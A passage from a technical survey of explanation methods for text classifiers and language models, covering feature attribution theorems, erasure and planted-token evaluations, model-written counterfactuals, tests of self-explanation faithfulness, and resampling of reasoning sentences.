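They also use a broader definition of a cause, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A feature is an actual cause if changing it would change the prediction under some setting of the other features. In the first model, "superb" and "wonderful" both qualify, because deleting either word changes the prediction once the other is gone. Under the narrower definition, neither word would count as a cause, even though the score depends entirely on the two of them.

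The researchers measured necessity by letting a counterfactual generator change only one feature and counting how often it produced a valid counterfactual. They measured sufficiency by freezing that feature, letting the generator change everything else, and recording how much its success rate fell. They tested the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, on 200 test cases per dataset.

On the German credit data, none of the top three features scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. Sufficiency scores were near zero on two of the three datasets and below 20% on the third, except with one generator that had trouble finding several different counterfactuals. On the German data, the correlation between how often a generator called DiCE changed a feature and the feature's LIME or SHAP score stayed below 0.25 and was sometimes negative. The two features that DiCE changed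 most often ranked 13th and 18th by LIME score. On the hospital admissions data, which has 222 features, even LIME's and SHAP's scores had almost no correlation with each other.

Some of this disagreement comes from the way they measured it. They asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, but a feature with only two possible values can provide just one, so its necessity can't exceed one in eight. The sufficiency test is also very demanding, because the generator can set the other 19 features in the German dataset to any values. Few single features could keep the prediction unchanged under those conditions, and a single word in a long review would be even less likely to.

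The researchers also used tables of ages, incomes and loan grades rather than texts, and they tested LIME and SHAP but no gradient method. Only the definitions carry over to text, not the percentages. *β* is especially hard to apply to text because it isn't obvious what the rest of a review may change into.

### Why an attribution can be compatible with opposite behaviour

The two-word table shows a pair of different models with the same integrated gradients attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs exist for almost any question about how a model responds to a feature.

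Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The user looks at the attribution for an example *x* and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model near *x*, such as whether the output rises or falls as feature *j* increases. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of recognising each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. The theorem says that

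$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around *x*, and the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

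A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose *x* = 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then makes the attribution *f*(1) − *f*(0), regardless of the values of *f* between 0 and 1. Suppose one model is *f(x)* = *x*, and another rises as 1.5*x* until *x* = 0.8 and then falls as 2 − *x*. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1, so both get an attribution of 1, but near *x* = 1 the first is rising and the second is falling. A user who raises the feature because its positive score suggests the output will increase will be right about the first model and wrong about the second. With more features, the same construction works for a model that depends only on feature *j*, and linearity keeps the other features from changing the score of *j*.

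People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In the one-feature case, a score of zero means only that the output at *x* equals the average output over the baseline.

A worst-case theorem might not matter much if real models rarely behaved like the worst case. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features around 20 examples, and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict these changes from the attributions. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the eight datasets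 contained text.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients. The researchers prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly distinguishes models that are sensitive to the change from those that are not. But this guarantee is of little use for text, where the smallest possible change is replacing or removing a word.

The theorem's implications for words are also less clear. The researchers say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. If that word is the only feature and the baseline is its absence, completeness makes the attribution equal to the effect of deleting the word. The table shows that the two no longer match when a second word is added, so the problem remains even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training tends to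 produce models for which attributions are informative.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. A single score of 1 for "wonderful" and "superb" together would be correct for both models in the table, but it wouldn't show whether deleting one of the words is enough.

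Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For a question about words, that means making counterfactual edits.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Attributions may still be good at a more modest task, such as identifying the words a classifier has learned to rely on. Bastings and colleagues tested this by planting a rule in the training data, so that they knew which tokens mattered. They inserted two made-up tokens, #0 and #1, into extra training examples and set the labels according to the rule. In the simplest version, #0 meant label 0 and #1 meant label 1. In another, these tokens affected the label only if a third made-up token was also present. In the last, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

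Before testing any explanations, the researchers checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test examples that all contained a planted rule, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. On ordinary test examples, the classifiers that had learned the rules were almost as accurate as those trained on the original data.

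The table shows results for two types of classifier, BERT and an older recurrent network (LSTM), on short film reviews from SST-2. Each score is the share of planted tokens that ranked first for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the other rules.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token with context | BERT: order | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token with context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
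| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(The rows for the mean gradient and integrated gradients use log-odds, and the baseline for integrated gradients is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.)

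For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient did best, although other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's components instead gave much worse results. The L2 norm was mediocre on the LSTM's two-token rules, where gradient times input did better.

Integrated gradients has the strongest mathematical justification of these methods, but its results depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT on longer film reviews with the single-token rule, it found the planted token 99% of the time with the mask token as the baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with the padding token. Someone investigating a real classifier has no planted token they can use to check which baseline is right.

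These results date from 2021 and come from one trained copy of each classifier, so they are weak evidence of how a current language model would behave. But they show that gradients can identify the words behind a prediction, at least when the rule is simple and always holds. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this, because it does not cover plain gradients or the particular models that training produces.

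A list of scores still leaves the rule unclear. For the order rule, a perfect explanation highlights #0 and #1 but doesn't show that their order matters. Swapping the two tokens would flip the label and reveal the rule in one query. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores show neither the model's logic nor how its inputs interact. They didn't test any method that searches for a minimal edit, so their results don't show whether one would have found that swap.

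### Testing scores by erasing words

Without a planted rule, researchers usually test a ranking by erasing words. If *r* is the set of top-ranked tokens, the two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here *x* \ *r* is the text without those tokens, and *f(r)* is the output for those tokens alone. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the tokens alone should preserve the prediction. In the two-word example, picking out "superb" gives 0 on both measures if either word is enough and 1 on both if both words are needed. A correct explanation can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

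Raw values are also hard to interpret, because erasing any words tends to disturb a model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random ones. They keep the top-ranked 20% of the tokens, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{f(r) - f(\emptyset)}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)}$$

*f*(∅) is the output for an empty text. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should score about 50%.

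They remove the other tokens in two ways. Deletion leaves only the chosen tokens. Retrieval infill replaces the others with tokens from other texts in the dataset and blocks words that would give away the label. In their example, the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" from the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which preserves 79% of the prediction and beats 92% of the random sets. Infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39% and beats 68%. Infill keeps the original length, but neither result is a sentence a reviewer would write.

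#### Worse than random

In their main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. They ranked tokens by gradient and by attention, giving 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations, made up of 14 of the 28 that used gradients and 4 of the 28 that used attention.

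In the published examples of failure, gradient attribution selected words such as "a" at the start of a review instead of the adjectives. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", it selected "a" and beat none of the random sets.

The count of 18 somewhat overstates the problem. Nine of the 18 win rates were at least 45%, and the intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for five other results extend 2 to 6 points on either side. Some of those nine explanations may therefore be no worse than chance, though an explanation that only matches chance is also useless. The clear failures include a gradient win rate of 29.5% for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But gradients also had the highest win rate in the experiment, 97.2%, for Llama 3.1 on the same dataset.

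GPT-2's result also depended on the prompt. In a separate test of three prompts for the same task, its gradient win rates were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. With each prompt, the model chose the right answer about a third of the time, which is what guessing among three answers would achieve. If the model was guessing, it is unclear what a faithful explanation should highlight.

#### When the removal method changes the ranking

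For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a slightly higher win rate than gradients under deletion (86.4% versus 83.7%) but a much lower one under infill (42.6% versus 83.4%). A researcher who used only one of these tests would therefore have chosen between attention and gradients based on which test it was.

Changing the removal method moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, while infill usually did on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. They recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

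Agreement between the two methods is better evidence, but both test whether the chosen words can preserve the prediction without the rest, not whether changing those words would flip it. An explanation could score well on both and still not help someone who wants to know what to edit.

### Whether these tests favour edits by construction

LIME chooses its words by deleting words and observing the output. Comparing explanations by deleting words therefore gives LIME an advantage over the gradient, which is computed without deletions. In the extreme case, a program could try every set of ten words and choose the one with the highest comprehensiveness. That set would have the best possible score by definition, so the score would provide no further information about the explanation.

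This advantage can't account for the gradients' poor results in the main ICE experiment, though, because attention scores and random sets of words don't come from deletion either. Methods with the advantage also don't always win. In a further test on BERT, LIME significantly beat the random sets on 11.4% of short reviews, while the gradient did so on none. On long reviews, the gradient significantly beat the random sets on 57.4%, and LIME did so on none.

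A method with a reported rate of 0% could still have succeeded on almost 10% of the texts. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covers all 500 texts, a method has to beat every random set on at least 50 of them before any result counts as significant.

An erasure test favors LIME more than it favors a minimal edit, because LIME and the test both remove words, while a minimal edit replaces them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" or "bad", which a classifier labels positive and negative respectively. Suppose an explanation correctly picks the last word in both cases. Erasing that word makes the sentences identical, so the classifier must give them the same label, and the test counts one of the two correct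 explanations as a failure.

They propose a different score. For the words that an explanation picks, a program searches for replacements that flip the label. The score is the share of texts where it succeeds, divided by the average distance between the original and edited texts:

$$C = \frac{\text{validity}}{\text{proximity}}$$

This solves the problem with "good" and "bad", but it favours edit-based explanations, since it defines an important word as one whose replacement easily flips the label. It can also give irrelevant words high importance. Replacing "the" with "terrible" in "the acting" may well turn a review negative, although "the" had nothing to do with the original label. The distance in the formula discourages such replacements only if it reflects differences in meaning.

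Ge and colleagues report that their score agreed best with the true importance of the words in logistic regression models, where the weights are known. Each word in such a model contributes separately to the log-odds, so the model is a poor test of cases like the one where either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough.

A more recent measure has a similar weakness. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had language models name the most important words in a review, masked those words, and asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flipped. With three masked words in product reviews of about 11 words, this succeeded at least 93% of the time for every way of choosing the words. The study did not compare these results with masking random words. Filling any three gaps in so short a review might be enough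 to flip its sentiment, and a comparison like the one in ICE would show whether the chosen words mattered more than random ones.

Planted rules avoid these circular comparisons because the researcher knows the correct explanation in advance. But an artificial token that perfectly predicts the label is much easier to find than anything a classifier learns from ordinary reviews.

### Access, cost and what the reader gets

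| | Access | Work for one text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | weights | one run of the model forwards and one backwards | a score for each token |
| Integrated gradients | weights and a choice of baseline | typically 100 to 1,000 such runs | scores that add up to a difference in output |
| LIME, SHAP | queries | 100 to 1,000 queries | a score for each token |
| Minimal edit | queries, and gradients for some editors | depends on the search | an altered text |

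The query figures for LIME and SHAP come from Tan and colleagues at American Express, who consider that many calls to a large language model too expensive for a single classification. For someone with the weights, the plain gradient needs by far the least computation of the methods here. Integrated gradients needs more, though Bastings and colleagues found that 1,000 steps were rarely better than 100. It can also need a lot of memory, which is why Basu and Chakraborty left it out for models with seven billion parameters or more. Most users of commercial models have no access to gradients, so they can only choose among methods that query the model.

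The results also differ in how easily someone else can check them. If an investigator reports that replacing "great" with "fine" flips the label, anyone with access to the model can confirm it with one query. A gradient score of 0.31 for "great" can't be confirmed this way, because it doesn't predict the outcome of any particular edit. But the scores cover the whole text, so in a 200-word review they may draw attention to a word that nobody would have thought to change.

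Many editors, including MiCE, therefore use gradients to decide where to edit, then query the model to check whether the edit works. Jung and colleagues rank the words by the size of the gradient and change them one at a time until the target label reaches a probability of 0.9. They use the size because they don't know yet which way each embedding will move, and they accept that this may add steps.

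When an editor uses the gradient to choose which words to change, an error in the gradient slows the search and can make the edit longer than necessary. It doesn't make the result false, because the final query to the model measures the edit's real effect. If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for the top score, both have a gradient of zero, and the editor will try other words first. It may flip the label by adding criticism elsewhere in the review, without changing the two words that produced the score.

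## Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

A model that follows instructions can write the edit itself, so an investigator needs neither gradients nor a separate editing program. The procedure takes three queries. First, the investigator asks the model to classify a text, such as a film review, and it answers "negative". The investigator then asks for a change to the review that would have made the model answer "positive". Finally, the investigator gives the model only the edited review in a new conversation and checks whether it answers "positive". The edited review is a self-generated counterfactual. Offered as an explanation, it is a prediction of how the model would respond to a text it has not yet classified.

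### Why the last query needs a new conversation

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models for counterfactuals on six datasets. They ran the last query in a new conversation and also at the end of the old one. One of the tasks was school mathematics. In their example, a parcel starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a new conversation the model answered 26. (A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.)

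The table shows how often four of the models gave the target number when they solved their own revised problems.

| Model | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% | 54% |

The old conversation still contains the request for an answer of 25, so the model can probably repeat the number without solving anything. An investigator who checked only the old conversation would have thought Mistral Small explained itself well. The old conversation can also lower the score. On short film reviews, DeepSeek-R1 32B reached the target label 92% of the time in a new conversation and 54% in the old one. Since the old conversation can raise or lower the score, no fixed correction would remove the error.

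### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

The new conversation shows whether an edit changes the model's answer, but not whether a smaller edit would have changed it too. Mayne and colleagues could check both, because they had recorded each model's answer to every possible description in their small tables of people and houses. In three tasks, the models judged whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. These judgements didn't need to be accurate, because the counterfactuals are about the model's answers, not about real incomes or patients.

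They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over the *p* features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

The excess distance is *d(z, z′)* minus the distance to the nearest input that flips the answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 70B put a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors above $1.5 million. When asked for a version below that price, it proposed 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The area ranges over 9,500 square feet, and bathrooms and floors each range over 3, so the distance is

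$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{6000}{9500} + 0 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\right) \approx 0.41$$

Suppose the model's answer would already have changed at 7,000 square feet with everything else the same. The nearest flip would then be at a distance of 0.03, and the excess distance would be 0.38.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3. They first asked for a revision that would change the answer. Separately, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure its size. The table shows averages over the seven models. The excess distance covers only the revisions that changed the answer.

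| Request and task | Answer flipped | Excess distance | Exactly the nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any revision: income | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Any revision: house prices | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Any revision: heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Smallest revision: income | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| Smallest revision: house prices | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Smallest revision: heart disease | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

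When the models could make any revision, their edits nearly always changed the answer but were much too large. Averaged over all models and tasks, only 2.9% were the smallest edit that would have changed it. o3's edits changed its answer every time, but when it had to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. An edit that large shows almost nothing about why o3 judged the original house to be cheap.

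Asking for the smallest revision raised the share of exact answers to 14.9%, but most edits no longer changed the model's prediction. In the heart disease task, a clinician who relied on one of these edits would have been wrong about the model almost three times out of four. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

The small excess distances in the lower half of the table make the models look better than they were. A tiny change flips the answer only if the original was already close to the boundary, and such a change can hardly overshoot. The average also leaves out edits that were too small to flip the answer. For future work, Mayne and colleagues suggest a measure that includes them.

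#### Looking for the cause

One possible explanation for the failures is that the models' answers change with the wording of the question, so there is no fixed boundary to find. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, with random sampling. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed with all 50 wordings. The researchers ran this test on one model and one task.

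The models might also have been unable to calculate the distance. When the researchers showed them a house and asked which of four others was nearest, the models without extended reasoning chose correctly 58 to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%. Poor arithmetic may therefore have limited some of the models, but not o3, whose smallest revisions still failed at least half the time on every task. The choice of distance measure doesn't explain the failures either. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate fell from 100% to between 12% and 15% with each of the four measures the researchers tried.

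A third possibility is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The texts discussed what generally makes houses expensive, but none included a prediction of the model's own answer for the revised house. The researchers then told the model to follow a six-step plan, which included imagining the revised house in a new conversation, predicting its answer and adjusting the edit, for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but its flip rate on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions of its own answers seemed to be wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

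These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so later ones may do better. An investigator can shrink an oversized edit with a few more queries. In the house example, they could restore the two missing bathrooms, ask again, and leave them in if the answer is still "below". They could then do the same for the floor, and for the area in steps. The result might not be the nearest flip, but it would contain no change that could be dropped without reversing the answer.

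### Model size and the flip rate

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They classified each edited text in a separate step. Larger models flipped their own answers much more often, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. In a regression controlling for task, model family and prompt, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

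With the simplest prompt on film reviews, almost all of the gain in that average came before the largest models. Llama's flip rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Qwen's rose from 17% at 1.5 billion to 92% at 32 billion and 94% at 72 billion. The smallest Llama model changed about half of the text and still almost never flipped its label. This may not be a failure of self-knowledge specifically, because the model may have been unable to follow the instructions, or it may have given nearly every review the same label, in which case no edit would have helped.

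Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on their tasks, which is compatible with the newer result. The smallest model in their 2025 experiment had 27 billion parameters, and flip rates in the newer experiment were already high at that size. When asked for any revision, their models also flipped nearly every answer, but they did badly at finding the *nearest* flip. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not how near the flip was, and a review can keep 90% of its words while its sentiment moves far past the boundary.

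The results also depend on the task. The prompts for film reviews asked for minimal changes too, yet the large models flipped more than 80% of their labels. Changing "dull" to "gripping" is a small edit that greatly changes the sentiment. Adding two years to someone's age is a small change by any measure, and there is no word the model could choose that would obviously change the label.

Other experiments show a weaker effect of size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with their plain prompt, the larger of two models from the same developer had the higher flip rate in 12 of 18 comparisons, although their text states that smaller models did better. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between Qwen2.5 models on e-SNLI, with flip rates of 64.8% at 7 billion parameters, 67.2% at 14 billion and 64.2% at 32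 billion. It used a different prompt from Kalyvas and colleagues, and three labels instead of two. The paper mainly tested whether quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, damages self-explanations. Quantization lowered the explanations' faithfulness scores by at most 3.9% on average.

#### Listing the important words first

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. To see whether the edits looked sensible, they calculated the share of changes that fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the label. This prompt had the highest share of the three tested in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and it also kept the most of the original text in 15.

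But in 13 of the 20 combinations, listing the words first flipped the answer less often than a prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. Compared with the simplest prompt, it gave a higher flip rate in 11 combinations, but a lower one for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had similarly mixed results with a prompt of this kind, which lowered the flip rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 90% to 47% on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people.

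A person comparing the edits would probably prefer the ones from this prompt because they are shorter and change words that people consider important. These qualities make the edits more plausible but not more faithful.

### Why a flip is weak evidence of self-knowledge

Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate the kind of edit they wanted with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." In the edited version, the film is "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit would flip the label of any competent sentiment classifier. Someone who knows English could write it without knowing how a particular model classifies reviews.

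One way to look for self-knowledge would be to run the same edits on other models. If a model's edits flipped its own label 94% of the time and comparable models' labels 93% of the time, nearly all of its success would come from general knowledge about reviews. If the edits flipped its own label much more often than the others', they would have to contain something specific to that model. Limiting the size of the edit also makes a flip more informative, because a model that may change only one word can't replace the whole review with its opposite.

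### From counterfactual edits to written explanations

A chatbot asked to explain itself usually gives a few sentences of reasons, and counterfactual inputs can test those too. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a text until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of the inserted words. They used T5-base, a small model by today's standards, which they had trained to give both an answer and an explanation.

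In one example, a sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the model had to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from it. It answered that this was uncertain, because not all men are tall. After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered that the sentences contradicted each other. Its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention the colour.

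Atanasova and colleagues tested four ways of training the model on three datasets. For the least faithful version on each dataset, they found such a failure in 37%, 52% and 59% of the test texts. They emphasise that these figures are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. Each of their two search methods could try 16 insertions per text, and one failure was enough for the text to count, so more attempts would have found more failures.

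They also acknowledge that an inserted word may change the answer by drawing the model towards other parts of the text, in which case an explanation that omits the word could be correct. They assume this is rare, but some of their insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and the paraphrase experiments showed that harmless rewording alone can change answers.

In a second test, the researchers built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the model gave the same answer. On one dataset, the model had to pick which of two sentences violated common sense, and they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. The model changed its choice in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on how they had trained it.

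#### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2025 experiment, report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that random insertions produce inputs unlike real data. They also think a good explanation should not only mention a word but help someone predict what the model will do next.

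They gave a model a description of, say, a patient, and recorded its diagnosis and its explanation. They then chose another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, saw the first patient, the diagnosis and the new patient, and guessed what the first model would answer. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

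$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, and the NSG is 0.33.

The tests covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with results averaged over five predictors. Explanations improved accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

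Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models sometimes answered the same question differently. Even always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's explanations gave 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, from a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. That explanation implied it would also continue if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve. The average NSG on these dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.

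#### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation may help the predictor simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another model, which belonged to a different family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
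| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation helped the predictor more than another model's did in all five families, and none of the 95% intervals around the differences includes zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could have supplied most of what the predictor learned. Hong and Roth's experiment supports this, since one model's reasoning also improved guesses about other models' answers.

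The 2026 result doesn't contradict the failures of 2025, even though both experiments used tables of data about people. A minimal counterfactual has to identify the exact cholesterol level at which the diagnosis would change. An explanation that mentions chest pain and high cholesterol can show a predictor which features matter, and in which direction, without giving that level. The researchers had also grouped the numbers into broad ranges such as "normal cholesterol".

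### Training models to explain themselves

Extra training might reward a model for predicting its own behaviour, even if ordinary training doesn't. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. Nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on, so they made approximate ones from the models' behaviour. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and found the word whose replacement most reduced the probability of the model's answer. To make a counterfactual, they had the model replace that word with one that fitted the model's second most likely answer. For example, "I hate waking up early" became "I love waking up early".

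They trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The table shows how often each model's one-word counterfactuals flipped that model's own answers on new texts.

| Task | 7B: before | 7B: after | 13B: before | 13B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
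| Topic of news articles | 9% | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Doi and colleagues also trained the models to name the most important word or to black it out. Across all three kinds of explanation, the scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on the correct labels brought little or no improvement, so practice at classification doesn't explain the gains. Training on one kind of explanation also helped with other kinds. For example, a model trained only to name the important word became better at writing counterfactuals.

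When the models could change any number of words, the flip rate for tweets rose after training from 35% to 50% for the larger model but fell slightly, from 25% to 23%, for the smaller one. The scores exclude explanations that broke the rules, such as one that changed two words when the limit was one. The figures before and after training may therefore cover different texts, which could account for part of the change.

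The one-word limit makes these flips more informative than a rewritten review, but the models may still have learned which words usually matter to any classifier. Training a model on the words that influenced a *different* model would help test this. If that raised the flip rate just as much, the training would have taught the model more about which words generally matter in tweets and news articles than about which words influence its own predictions.

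## Resampling sentences inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often thousands of words, before they answer. Each new word depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so the model's own sentences become part of its input. An investigator can change one of these sentences, as they might change a word in a review, and see whether the final answer changes.

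Investigators can have the model write the replacement sentences. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue from there, and repeat this many times. Each continuation, up to and including the answer, is called a rollout. Because the model picks words partly at random, the rollouts begin with different sentences, each of which the model might have written there anyway. This answers the objection that deleting words gives the model out-of-distribution text. Investigators don't need the model's weights or gradients, but they do need a model that will continue partly written reasoning.

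### With the sentence and without it

Interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer immediately takes less compute than resampling. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a model always works out the decisive fact late in its reasoning. Forced answers will be wrong until then, so the method assigns no importance to the earlier sentence that set up the calculation.

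They compare two sets of 100 rollouts instead. One set starts just after the sentence *S<sub>i</sub>* and so includes it. The other starts just before it, so the model writes some sentence *T<sub>i</sub>* in its place. Many of these replacements are near-copies of the original. The researchers therefore turn both sentences into numerical encodings and keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity of the two is below 0.8, written *T<sub>i</sub>* ≉ *S<sub>i</sub>*. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

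$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

*A* is the final answer with the original sentence, and *A′* is the answer without it. The score is 0 if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

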